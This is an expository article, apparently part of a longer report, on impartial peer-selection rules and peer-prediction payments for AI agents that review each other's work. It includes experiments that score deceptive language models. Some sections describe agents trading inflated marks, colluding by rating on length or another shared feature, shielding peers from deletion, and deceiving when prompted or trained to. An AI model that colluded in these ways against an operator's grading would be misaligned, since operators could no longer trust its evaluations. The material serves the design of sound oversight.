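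One simpler way to make a rule impartial is to use raters that are not candidates, like the arbiter in Anthropic's search for security flaws. This is easier with agents than with people, because an operator can start extra copies that only review. Using separate raters doesn't help if a rater's owner has another agent in the competition.

Another rule is to accept every report that scores above a fixed pass mark. An agent's marks for others then can't affect whether its own report passes, but the whole group can gain by inflating each other's marks. An operator who can accept only a few reports can't use this rule.

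### What the theorems guarantee

In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) study a simple version of the problem. Each of *n* agents can vote for any number of the others, and the rule must choose exactly *k* winners, where *k* is less than *n*. The aim is to choose the agents with the most votes. Each agent cares only about whether it wins.

Their first theorem is that no impartial rule without a lottery can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible total, however small. Such a guarantee would require the rule to choose at least one agent with a vote whenever there is one. The proof shows that this is impossible by counting:

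1. When nobody votes, at least one agent loses. Call it Z, and consider only votes for Z. Each of the other *n* − 1 agents either votes for Z or doesn't, so there are 2^(*n*−1) possible patterns.
2. If Z has any votes, it is the only agent with any, so the rule must choose it. Z therefore wins in 2^(*n*−1) − 1 patterns, which is an odd number.
3. No other agent's vote can affect whether that agent wins. The patterns in which it wins therefore come in pairs that differ only in its own vote, so their number is even.
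4. Adding up the wins of all the agents gives an odd number. But every pattern has *k* winners, which makes *k* × 2^(*n*−1) wins, an even number. This is a contradiction.

The result holds even if the rule rejects only one agent.

Holzman and Moulin proved a related result in 2013 for a single prize when each agent must nominate exactly one other. As Olckers and Walsh explain, no impartial rule without a lottery can meet two modest conditions at once: an agent that everyone else nominates always wins, and an agent that nobody nominates never wins. *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion* (2022) notes that one of Holzman and Moulin's rules keeps the winner within about *n*/2 nominations of the leader, so with 100 agents the winner could still be about 50 nominations behind.

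Selection rules that use randomness do much better. Alon and colleagues prove that if a rule randomly assigns each agent to one of two groups and takes about half the winners from each, the winners' expected vote total is at least a quarter of the best possible. The worst case is a single winner and a single vote. The vote counts only if the voter and the candidate are in different groups, which has a probability of about ½, and the rule must then draw the winner from the candidate's group, which also has a probability of ½.

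The guarantee improves as the number of winners, *k*, grows. With about *k*^(1/3) groups, the best possible total is at most 1 + O(1/*k*^(1/3)) times the expected total, so the proportional loss shrinks towards zero.

No impartial rule for picking a single winner can guarantee more than half of the highest vote total on average. If two agents vote for each other, one of them wins with probability at most ½. If that agent withdraws its vote, its chance can't change, because the rule is impartial, even though it is now the only agent that has received a vote. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) gives a rule that guarantees half. The rule goes through the agents in random order, keeping a provisional winner, and counts an agent's votes only once that agent can no longer win.

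These are worst-case guarantees, and the worst cases have almost no votes. When many agents rate each report, the losses are usually much smaller.

### Good candidates in the same group

A partition rule makes mistakes when the best candidates are in the same group. If the operator splits the six agents into two groups of three at random, A and B are together 40% of the time, and one of them must lose. Usually C then wins in the other group, but in 10% of splits A, B and C are all together and D wins. The average total quality of the winners is

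0.6 × 170 + 0.3 × 168 + 0.1 × 150 = 167.4

Plain averaging gives 170 if everyone is honest and 168 if C cheats, so in this example the rule lowers the result by slightly more than the cheating it prevents would. The comparison would be different if several agents cheated.

Exact Dollar Partition reduces this loss by basing the number of winners in each group on the marks that group receives. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2016) describes the rule. Each agent divides exactly one point among the agents it reviews, all of them outside its own group. A group that receives a third of all the points gets a third of the places, which go to its highest-scoring members. The rule remains impartial because an agent always gives other groups one point in total, so it can't change its own group's share.

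The shares are rarely whole numbers. Aziz and colleagues prove that no fixed way of rounding them can both keep the rule impartial and always select exactly *k* agents. They therefore round by a lottery in which each group's expected number of places equals its share.

In one example, 18 agents form three groups of six and compete for six places. The reviewers think four of the best six are in the first group and two are in the second. A plain partition rule takes two from each group, so it rejects two of the best six. Exact Dollar Partition selects all six.

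Aziz and colleagues also ran simulations based on a US National Science Foundation pilot in which applicants for funding reviewed each other's proposals. With 130 proposals and 30 places, Exact Dollar Partition chose about one fewer of the top proposals than plain averaging with honest reviewers, and plain partition missed about one more than that. This loss is small, but the simulated reviewers made independent errors, which copies of one model would not.

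Giving every agent one point to give also removes the effect of leniency, because a generous reviewer has no more to give than a strict one. But the totals don't show how good the work is overall. An agent that reviews seven bad reports still has to give away its whole point, so the winners may all be bad. The rule can help choose the best reports, but it can't determine whether any of them are good enough.

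### Splitting a conference in two

Conferences are harder to split because papers have several authors and authors have several papers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review*, divide reviewers and papers into two halves, keeping each reviewer in the same half as any paper they have a conflict of interest with, such as their own, and have each half review the other's papers. They prove that no reviewer can change the final position of a paper they have a conflict with. If every reviewer ranks the papers they read from one set above the others they read, the final ranking also places that whole set above the rest.

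This requires enough reviewers in each half. If each paper needs three reviews and each reviewer can do six, neither half can have more than two papers for each reviewer in the other half.

Xu and colleagues tested whether such a split was possible with submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. In 2017, 133 of the 489 papers formed one cluster connected through their authors, and the whole cluster had to stay on one side. Excluding the 50 best-connected of the 1,417 authors from reviewing reduced the largest cluster to 18 papers. With the 911 papers from 2018, the split lowered the average match between reviewers' expertise and their papers by 11%. A random split lowered it by about as much, so the loss comes from halving the choice of reviewers, not from separating people with conflicts. Xu and colleagues calculated these results from the submissions, and the conference did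 not use the rule.

An operator of AI agents could apply the same method to links between agents that have the same owner, or between an agent and its sub-agents. It could also put each model family in its own half, so that no agent rates a member of its own family. Differences in how severely the families rate would matter less than usual, because the rule compares reports only with others in the same half. But if one family did much better work, taking equal numbers from each half would waste places on the weaker one.

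### Testing for false low marks

Since impartial rules have drawbacks, it helps to know whether raters are marking rivals down. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, designed a test for reviewers who rank the work they read. For each reviewer, the test compares the final position of the reviewer's own work with the average position it would have had if the reviewer had ranked at random. It adds up these differences, then repeats the calculation many times with the authors' names shuffled. If the real rankings help the reviewers' own work more than nearly all of the shuffled versions do, the test reports manipulation.

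An honest ranking can also help its author by luck, but shuffling shows how often this happens. Stelmakh and colleagues prove that the test, when set to a 5% level, raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. They assume that reviewers receive work at random and that honest errors are unrelated to the reviewer's own work. The second assumption is doubtful for agents, because an agent that took care to avoid a flaw in its own work may be especially strict about that flaw in others' work, even if it isn't trying to win.

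To try out the test, they had 55 students play a ranking game in which the goal was to cheat. Each player had a value from 1 to 20 and ranked four others. In the first round, half of those whose strategy was clear reversed the true order, which on average gains nothing. By the fourth round, 96% had learned to put their closest competitors last.

With honest rankings for comparison, the test detected the cheating in 61% of trials based on the first round and 100% based on the fourth. Without them, it never detected cheating in more than 17% of trials. In the fifth round, when the students knew they were playing against each other, it detected 9% at best, which Stelmakh and colleagues attribute mainly to an unlucky assignment of players. The test therefore works well mainly when the operator already has some trustworthy rankings. Even then, it detects manipulation somewhere in the group but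 doesn't identify who was responsible.

An operator can test agents more directly by having two copies of a rater mark the same reports, one with its own report in the competition and one without. If the competing copy consistently gives close rivals lower marks than the other copy does, competition is the likely cause.

### A trade between groups

Under an impartial rule, an agent can't benefit from its own false report, but its allies can. In the example with groups {A, C, E} and {B, D, F}, suppose C and D agree to help each other. C scores D at 100 and B at zero, while D scores C at 100 and A at zero. Everyone else is honest.

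| Agent | Marks come from | Honest average | Average after the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, D, F | 90 | 60 |
| **C** | B, D, F | 78 | **85.3** |
| E | B, D, F | 50 | 50 |
| B | A, C, E | 80 | 53.3 |
| **D** | A, C, E | 60 | **73.3** |
| F | A, C, E | 40 | 40 |

C and D win, and the two best agents lose. The total quality of the winners falls from 170 to 138, a much bigger loss than C could cause by cheating alone under plain averaging.

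Impartiality even makes such trades easier. Under plain averaging, D takes a risk by helping C, because C might take the place D wanted. Under the partition rule, D's marks can't affect its own chances, so D loses nothing by helping C. This makes *c* zero in the earlier condition for lasting reciprocity, δ ≥ *c*/*b*, so the condition always holds. C and D don't need to expect another round, because neither would gain by breaking its promise.

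Aziz and colleagues point out that their rule resists collusion within a group, so an operator can put suspected allies in the same group. But the operator has to know who they are. If 100 agents are split at random into equal groups, two secret allies end up in different groups about half the time with two groups (50/99) and 81% of the time with five (80/99). More groups can make the selection more accurate when there are many winners, but they also separate more allies.

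Alon and colleagues prove that rules under which no coalition can misreport in a way that benefits all its members guarantee little more than choosing at random. If nobody votes, at least two agents each win with a probability of at most *k*/(*n* − 1). If these two then vote for each other, the rule must leave at least one of them no better off. If that agent now withdraws its own vote, its chance must stay the same, although it is the only agent to receive a vote. The rule therefore can't guarantee more than *k*/(*n* − 1) of the best possible vote total. When choosing 10 winners from 100 agents, that is 10.1%, compared with 10% for a lottery.

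The proof requires only coalitions of two agents. It covers rules that use only the agents' votes and can't pay or fine anyone, so an operator that checks some of the work can do better. The National Science Foundation's pilot, which was not impartial, had a similar weakness. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), an analysis by Naghizadeh and Liu found that even two applicants working together could do significant harm.

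The theorems assume that each agent pursues only its own success, but an agent that favours its own model family, or tries to save a peer from deletion, will help others without an agreement or anything in return.

### Effort and blind spots

An agent whose marks can't affect its own result has no reason to lie, but it also has no reason to read the work. Olckers and Walsh note that such an agent is indifferent between an honest report and any other. If an honest review takes 1 point of effort, as in the example of agents A and B, the agent does better by giving random marks. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reviewers put in less effort under an impartial rule. Instructions and training may still make an agent review carefully.

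Splitting the agents into groups also doesn't correct shared errors. If all six agents run on the same model and overlook the same flaw, the rule will select a report with that flaw as readily as a sound one, even if every agent marks honestly.

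## Peer prediction: rewarding reports that predict other reports

Rewarding accurate reviews would give agents a reason to read the work, but an operator who already knew which reviews were accurate wouldn't need them. Peer prediction instead rewards a rater according to how well its report predicts another rater's report on the same work. The reward can be money, or points that an agent is trained to collect. If two raters can't communicate, judging the work honestly should be the easiest way for them to predict each other. Most of the difficulties arise when they have an easier way to do so.

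### Paying for a forecast

Suppose a reviewer believes that a program has a 70% chance of passing hidden tests that the operator will run later. If the operator pays the reviewer the probability it gave to the actual result, a forecast of 70% earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100% earns 0.70. The reviewer therefore does better by exaggerating.

The logarithmic scoring rule pays the natural logarithm of that probability instead. A reviewer that believes the chance is *p* and reports *q* expects to earn

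*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

The slope of this expression is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* = *p*, so reporting the true belief gives the highest average score. In the example, an honest 70% scores −0.61 on average and an exaggerated 90% scores −0.76. A forecast of 100% risks an infinite loss. A rule is called strictly proper if the true belief is the only best report. The scores are never positive, but the operator can add a constant to all of them, or multiply them by the same positive number, without changing which report is best.

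### Another report in place of the outcome

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced the peer-prediction method, which applies a scoring rule when no outcome will ever be known. In the paper's example, half of all products are good. Raters have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones, so 65% of experiences are good. After a bad experience, a rater can calculate that the next rater still has a 54% chance of a good one. If the operator simply paid raters for matching each other, this rater would expect to earn more by reporting a good experience.

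Under the peer-prediction method, the rater still reports only "good" or "bad", and the operator turns the report into a forecast. "Good" becomes a 71% chance that another rater will report "good", and "bad" becomes a 54% chance. The operator then uses the logarithmic rule to score the forecast against the other rater's actual report. After a bad experience, an honest report scores −0.69 on average and a false one −0.75. Honesty is therefore each rater's best choice if the others are honest, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

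The difference between −0.69 and −0.75 is small, so the payments may have to be large. In this example, the operator would have to multiply them by more than 40 to offset 1 point of effort spent reading the work, and by about the same factor to outweigh a favour worth 3 points, like the one agents A and B could earn by inflating each other's reviews.

### Why the prior has to be shared

The operator can make these forecasts only if it knows how common good products are and how often raters misjudge them. The raters must also agree with the operator's figures, which is called the common-prior assumption. When this assumption fails, raters may earn more by reporting dishonestly.

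For example, a rater may have reason to think that only 20% of the products are good, while the operator's formula still uses 50%. After a good experience, this rater believes another rater has a 58% chance of reporting "good". The formula converts a "good" report into a forecast of 71% and a "bad" report into a forecast of 54%, which is closer to 58%. The rater expects a score of −0.72 from an honest "good" and −0.68 from a false "bad", so it reports "bad". An agent that has often reviewed the same author could easily be in this position.

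Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the figures from past ratings, but if those ratings were inflated, the estimates will be too. They also suggest asking raters what they expect before they see the work. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) proves that a large and varied enough pool of raters can approximately replace a shared prior.

Peer prediction also has difficulty when a rater knows how its peer tends to judge. Miller and colleagues compare such a rater to an employee who says whatever the boss is likely to think, and note that no scoring rule can recover the employee's own opinion. An agent whose peer is a copy of itself may be able to predict that peer's judgment very well.

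### Why "always high" pays best

Two agents each give a report either a high or a low mark. In an example from Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, the probabilities of their honest opinions are as follows:

| | B thinks high | B thinks low |
|---|---|---|
| **A thinks high** | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| **A thinks low** | 0.15 | 0.30 |

If the operator pays 1 point whenever the two marks match, honest agents earn 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 on average. Neither gains by lying if the other is honest. An agent that thinks the report deserves a high mark expects the other to agree 73% of the time (0.40/0.55), and one that thinks it deserves a low mark expects agreement 67% of the time (0.30/0.45). But if both always give a high mark, each earns 1 point every time without reading anything. This is an uninformative equilibrium, because neither agent gains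 by changing only its own marks and the marks don't depend on quality.

The method of Miller and colleagues has the same weakness. In their example, honest raters earn −0.63 on average, but if everyone always reports "good", each earns ln 0.71 = −0.34. Larger payments make this worse because they multiply the gain from colluding as well as the reward for honesty. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) notes that honesty is typically not the highest-paying equilibrium of such methods. Shnayder and colleagues cite a proof that this is unavoidable when two raters choose between two marks for a single piece of work and report nothing else.

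One defence is to make the raters fund each other's payments, so that gains and losses always sum to zero. The group as a whole then can't gain by colluding, although some raters might gain at the expense of the rest.

### Subtracting agreement by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solve the problem of "always high" by using several pieces of work. Agents A and B both mark report X. A also marks report Y, and B marks report Z. The payment to each is

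1 if their marks on X match − 1 if A's mark on Y matches B's mark on Z

Y and Z are different reports, so marks on them match only by chance. In the example, each agent gives a high mark 55% of the time, so the chance of a match is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. Honest agents earn 0.70 − 0.505 = 0.195 on average. Agents that always give high marks always match on X, but they also always match on Y and Z, so they earn nothing.

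| What both agents report | Match on the same report | Match on different reports | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their honest opinion | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| Always high | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The result of a coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The opposite of their opinion | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| Whether the report is long (half are) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that reading carefully and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. Reporting the opposite pays the same only if both agents do it. The agents must not know which reports the operator will use for the subtraction, and the reports must look alike before the agents read them.

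When bad work is rare, the payment gives raters little reason to read what they rate. In the model, if each rater is right with probability *p* and a share *g* of the work is good, an honest rater earns 2(2*p* − 1)²*g*(1 − *g*) per report. Raters who are right 90% of the time earn 0.32 when half the work is good, but only 0.06 when 95% of it is. The operator can compensate by raising all payments, as long as it knows roughly how rare bad work is.

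### Agreeing about length

The last row of the table is a much bigger problem. If both agents give long reports a high mark and short ones a low mark, they always match on X. Half of the reports are long, so the agents match on Y and Z half of the time. Each agent earns 0.50, more than two and a half times what it would earn by being honest, and can choose its marks from file size alone.

Agents could also use features other than length, such as a table of contents, a confident tone or a particular file format. Using a feature present in a share *f* of the reports earns 1 − *f*² − (1 − *f*)² = 2*f*(1 − *f*), which is more than 0.195 when *f* is between about 11% and 89%.

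This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that each rater forms a single impression of the work and can use or ignore it. The theorem doesn't cover cases where raters also have a second impression that they share more closely. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown had raised it in 2016 and proposed checks against ground truth as an alternative.

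People would probably have to communicate to settle on the same feature of a report, since there are so many to choose from, but copies of one model may not need to. In Anthropic's case, 18 of 30 agents gave their branches the same name without agreeing to, and they might converge on a feature just as easily.

If one agent switches to rating by length while the other stays honest, and length is unrelated to quality, their ratings will match no more often than by chance and both will earn nothing. This protects honesty among raters that change their behaviour independently. But if an operator trains one model on these payments and uses copies of it as raters, all the copies change together. Training could then easily favour rating by whatever the copies detect most consistently, even if none of them intends to collude.

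Even completely honest copies distort the payments. Two copies that always reach the same verdict, right or wrong, and give high marks 55% of the time each earn 1 − 0.505 = 0.495. An operator who took high payments as a sign of good judgement would prefer these copies to the honest pair earning 0.195, even though that pair's disagreements might contain more information.

### More than two marks

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can cause inflation on a rating scale with more than two marks. When one rater thinks a report deserves a 4, another may be more likely than usual to think it deserves a 5. If so, two raters earn more by both giving a 5 to anything they think deserves a 4 or a 5, because they then also match when one thinks it deserves a 4 and the other a 5.

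Shnayder and colleagues checked how often the condition that makes Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule safe holds in 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. The assessments covered 104 questions, each with at most five possible marks. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible marks and for none of those with four or five.

Their solution, correlated agreement, counts two marks as matching if they occur together more often than chance would predict. For each pair of marks *i* and *j*, the operator calculates

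Δ(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*, *j*) − P(*i*)P(*j*)

where P(*i*, *j*) is the probability that one rater thinks the work deserves *i* and the other thinks it deserves *j*. The pair counts as a match if Δ is positive. In the example with two marks, Δ is 0.0975 for two high marks, 0.0975 for two low marks and −0.0975 for each split, so the rule is the same as before and honest raters again earn 0.0975 + 0.0975 = 0.195. On a longer scale, a 4 and a 5 can count as a match, and the raters have no need to turn 4s into 5s.

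The average payment is the sum of Δ over all the pairs of opinions that lead to matching marks. Honest raters collect every positive Δ and no negative ones, so no other strategy can earn more. A rater that gives the same mark to everything collects whole columns of Δ, each of which adds up to zero, so its average payment is zero.

Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee informed truthfulness, meaning that no strategy earns a higher reward than honesty and any strategy that ignores the work earns less. But some lies can earn as much as honesty. If 4s and 5s tend to occur with exactly the same marks, a rater loses nothing by giving a 5 to everything that deserves a 4. About half of the 104 questions had marks that were interchangeable in this way, so correlated agreement doesn't always discourage inflation.

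*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies reviewers whose impressions are finer than the reports they can give. A reviewer choosing between "good" and "bad" usually has a finer impression, such as a 60% suspicion of a serious flaw, and has to choose a threshold for reporting "bad". Suppose the operator rewards simple agreement and every reviewer uses a 50% threshold. If a reviewer with exactly a 50% suspicion expects others to say "good", it gets a higher reward by saying "good" too, so the threshold moves. The paper shows that most equilibria of several well-known methods disappear once raters have these finer impressions. It also proposes a method under which more of the possible thresholds are stable.

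### Paying for information or for surprise

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, pay each rater the mutual information between its reports and a peer's. Mutual information measures how much one report reveals about the other:

sum over all pairs of marks of P(*i*, *j*) × ln[P(*i*, *j*) / (P(*i*)P(*j*))]

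It is zero for raters that always give a high mark. In the example, it is 0.079 for honest raters.

A basic result in information theory is that altering a message can't increase the information it carries about something else. A rater that distorts its opinion therefore can't raise its payment, whatever the other raters do. This makes honesty a dominant strategy, which is stronger than an equilibrium because it doesn't depend on the others being honest.

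Kong and Schoenebeck's proof requires a very large number of similar tasks, so that the operator can estimate the probabilities accurately. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) later achieved dominant truthfulness with a fixed number. If everyone swaps "good" and "bad", the reports carry just as much information, so some ambiguity is unavoidable. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no truthful method can reward honest reporting strictly more than such swaps unless the operator knows something about the probabilities in advance.

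The guarantee still covers only distortions of a rater's own opinion. Two agents that report length would share ln 2 = 0.693 units of information, nearly nine times as much as the honest pair.

All these methods learn about the raters from many similar tasks. The other way to manage without advance knowledge is to ask the raters for it, as *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes. In Prelec's method, from *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004), each rater gives an opinion and forecasts how many others will share it. The method rewards opinions that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

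For example, if 30% of raters report a flaw and the average forecast was 15%, reporting the flaw earns roughly ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69, while reporting no flaw earns ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. Raters also earn points for accurate forecasts. The minority scores higher here, which could never happen if raters were rewarded simply for agreeing. The method works because a rater who notices a flaw has more reason to think others noticed it too, and so expects the group's forecast to be too low.

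Prelec's result requires a very large number of raters for each piece of work. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that a later version works with small groups but lets raters earn the maximum reward by all giving the same answer. An operator can run thousands of AI raters more easily than a survey can recruit thousands of people, but copies with the same blind spots lack the variety that the method assumes.

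### How people respond to the payments

Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat* (2014), ran the first controlled test of whether people settle on the honest equilibrium. Nearly 2,000 online workers played a Halloween game in which a group of children visit one of two houses, without knowing which. One house gives out 20% M&Ms and 80% gummy bears, and the other gives out 70% M&Ms and 30% gummy bears. Each child secretly gets one sweet and reports which kind it was to a clown, who pays according to all the children's reports.

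Each group played 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of the others' past reports. Gao and colleagues used a statistical model to infer each player's strategy, and a simpler method gave almost identical results.

| Payment rule | Honest players earn | Players who all say the same earn | Games that settled on the same answer | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
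| Matching on M&Ms pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% on M&Ms | About 5% |
| Matching on either sweet pays the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Full agreement is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | None | None |
| Full agreement pays very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

The last two rules stopped players from all giving the same answer but failed to make them honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players used a strategy close to answering at random, perhaps because the payments were too complicated to work out.

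In a fifth version, players earned $0.90 per round whatever they said, and two thirds of them were honest throughout, compared with only about 15% under the first rule. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction can do harm when answering honestly is no harder than answering strategically, because the payments lead people to look for answers that earn more than the truth.

The comparison with flat pay is imperfect because the players who received it played alone and saw nobody else's reports. The instructions also presented false claims as perfectly acceptable. Players could tell which sweet they had received without effort, whereas reviewing a long report takes work. Flat pay wouldn't motivate a reviewer to read the report, so peer prediction could still be useful for such reviews. The experiment also didn't test methods that subtract chance agreement, under which always giving the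 same answer earns nothing.

Other experiments are more encouraging. Shnayder and colleagues mention one in which uninformative equilibria didn't seem to be a problem, possibly because the large number of possible answers made it harder for people to coordinate. Gao and colleagues describe a survey in which psychologists admitted to questionable research practices more often when Prelec's method rewarded their answers. The extra admissions were probably honest, since people rarely confess to misconduct they didn't commit, but nobody could check them.

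### What a group can gain

Three claims about these methods are easy to confuse. The weakest is that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by lying when the others are honest. A stronger claim is that no other equilibrium gives raters a higher reward, so they have no reason to look for one. The strongest is that no coalition of raters can gain by changing their reports together. The table shows where the first two hold.

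| Method | Is honesty an equilibrium? | Can another equilibrium pay more? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | Only if each rater expects its peer to share its opinion | Yes |
| Miller and colleagues | Yes, with a shared prior | Yes |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Yes, with two marks | No |
| Correlated agreement | Yes | No, but some can pay the same |
| Mutual information | Yes, and dominant, with very many tasks | No, but swapped marks pay the same |
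| Prelec | Yes, with very many raters | No, in total across raters |

In *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, Han, Tao and colleagues (2025) calculate how large a coalition has to be to profit under a version of Miller and colleagues' method. In their example, each of 100 raters is scored against the other 99 using the Brier rule, another strictly proper rule, and earns the average of those scores. Two thirds of opinions are "high". A rater who thinks "high" expects another to agree 80% of the time, and one who thinks "low" expects agreement 60% of the time.

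An honest rater earns 0.627 on average. A member of a coalition that always reports "high" earns 0.92 against each fellow member, but only 0.52 against each honest rater. A coalition of *k* members therefore gains if

(*k* − 1)(0.92 − 0.627) > (100 − *k*)(0.627 − 0.52)

This requires at least 28 members. Under the logarithmic rule it would take 29.

These figures assume that members commit to the plan before they see the work. A member who then sees bad work loses more by reporting "high" and may be tempted to break the agreement. For the plan to be worthwhile to every member, whatever they see, the coalition needs 45 members. The lower figure is the safer assumption for AI agents, because one instruction can commit any number of copies in advance.

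Methods that use several tasks seem to do better. Under correlated agreement, honest reporting earns the maximum against every partner, so a coalition can't gain by distorting its members' own opinions, however large it is. But its members can use something other than their opinions. In the earlier example, members who report length earn 0.50 against each other and nothing against honest raters, if length is unrelated to quality. With 100 raters, this beats the honest 0.195 once

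(*k* − 1)/99 × 0.50 > 0.195

which takes 40 members, or fewer if they value the effort they save by not reading. In a pool of six, three are enough. Banning length as a criterion wouldn't help much, because the members could agree to use anything that they can all see, such as whether the number of letters in the title is even.

A ring of five among 100 raters is too small to profit from the payments in either example. But its members mainly want their work accepted, and these proofs assume that raters care only about the payments.

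## Peer prediction tested on language models

Language models make it possible to use peer prediction on written work. The methods above need short reports such as "good" or "bad", because the operator has to know how often two reports occur together, and nobody can count that for whole paragraphs. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so it can forecast a long answer or a written review.

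Most experiments with peer prediction on language models score the models' answers to questions. Only some score judgements of other work, which is what agents produce when they review each other. Good results with answers may not carry over to reviews, because a reviewer, unlike a model answering a question, may gain if the author does well.

### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Qiu and colleagues use three roles. The source is the participant whose answer earns the score, the target is another participant that answered the same question, and the expert is a separate model that tries to predict the target's answer. The source earns

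log P(target | source) − log P(target)

where P(target) is the probability that the expert gives to the target's answer after seeing only the question, and P(target | source) is the probability after it has also read the source's answer. The participants take turns in the first two roles.

Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a 20% chance. If reading the source's answer raises this to 50%, the source scores ln(0.50/0.20) = 0.92. If the answer misleads the expert and lowers the chance to 10%, the source loses 0.69. On average, over many questions, this is the same as rewarding the source for mutual information.

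The real answers typically ran to several hundred words, including the reasoning, and the expert assigned a probability to the whole text. It did not have to judge whether an answer was correct. The prompt included three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so that the expert could learn how the two tend to answer.

### What the theorems assume

The first theorem assumes that participants and experts share a prior, as the method of Miller and colleagues does, but here the program can compute the scores without being given that prior. If experts earn a reward for accurate forecasts, honest answers and honest forecasts form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected score. Like the mutual information guarantee, this one covers participants that distort their own answers, but not participants that all base their answers on a feature such as length.

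The second theorem, under which a large and varied pool can replace the shared prior, requires the agents' priors to be independent draws from one population and not to differ too much. Let *I*₀ be the most that one agent's answer can reveal about another's, and *L*₀ the largest disagreement between two agents about how likely an answer is, both on a logarithmic scale. Let |*A*| be the number of possible answers. If there are at least

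[16(*I*₀ + *L*₀) / ε] × ln[(*I*₀ + *L*₀)/ε + |*A*|/δ]

participants and as many experts, then with probability 1 − δ no agent can expect to gain more than ε by being dishonest while the others are honest.

With four possible answers, *I*₀ + *L*₀ = 3, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 2,260 participants and 2,260 experts. Smaller pools may work, but the theorem doesn't cover them. Copies of one model wouldn't count toward these totals, because they are not independent draws.

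### Training without an answer key

In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model to deceive and then tried to reverse the effect. They collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Training the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers made it much less accurate. Four ordinary copies of Llama-3.1-8B then answered questions, one of them with instructions to deceive, and an expert with only 135 million parameters made the predictions. The researchers then trained the deceptive model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers.

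Training on peer prediction scores recovered most of the lost accuracy, an impressive result given that the expert was about 60 times smaller than the model it helped to correct. Training on an LLM judge's marks worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. But three of the four participants were honest, so the experiment shows that training on the scores can make a model more honest when most participants already are. It doesn't show that the method works without an honest majority.

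### Weak experts and strong deceivers

In the evaluation experiments, the participants were copies of one model, some prompted to answer honestly and others to deceive. The participants had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the experts had 135 million to 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores separated honest participants from deceptive ones, and compared this with the performance of LLM judges that rated each answer from 1 to 10.

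The judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert, and it worked better as the size gap grew.

Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how much the expert depends on the source. An expert about as capable as the participants can mostly work out the answer alone, so the source's answer hardly changes the expert's prediction. A much weaker expert has to rely on the source, so an honest answer makes its prediction much better and a deceptive one makes it much worse, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

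This is plausible, but another of their tests fits it poorly. They paired an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model and counted how often the honest copy scored higher. The table shows the results for six participant models, from 360 million to 7 billion parameters. By chance, the honest copy would score higher 50% of the time.

| Expert | Honest copy scored higher, average | Range over six models |
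|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 62% | 53–67% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 74% | 66–81% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 58% | 44–70% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 72% | 58–79% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 73% | 67–80% |
| SmolLM, 360 million | 70% | 54–80% |

One of the two largest experts did best on average, and the other did second worst. The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as its size here, although none of these participants was as far ahead of the experts as in the main experiments. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers, so an operator still needs some ground truth.

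### When right answers score lower

An honest model can be wrong, so Qiu and colleagues tested for correctness by calculating the correlation between answers' scores and whether the answers were right. The participants were four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
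| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

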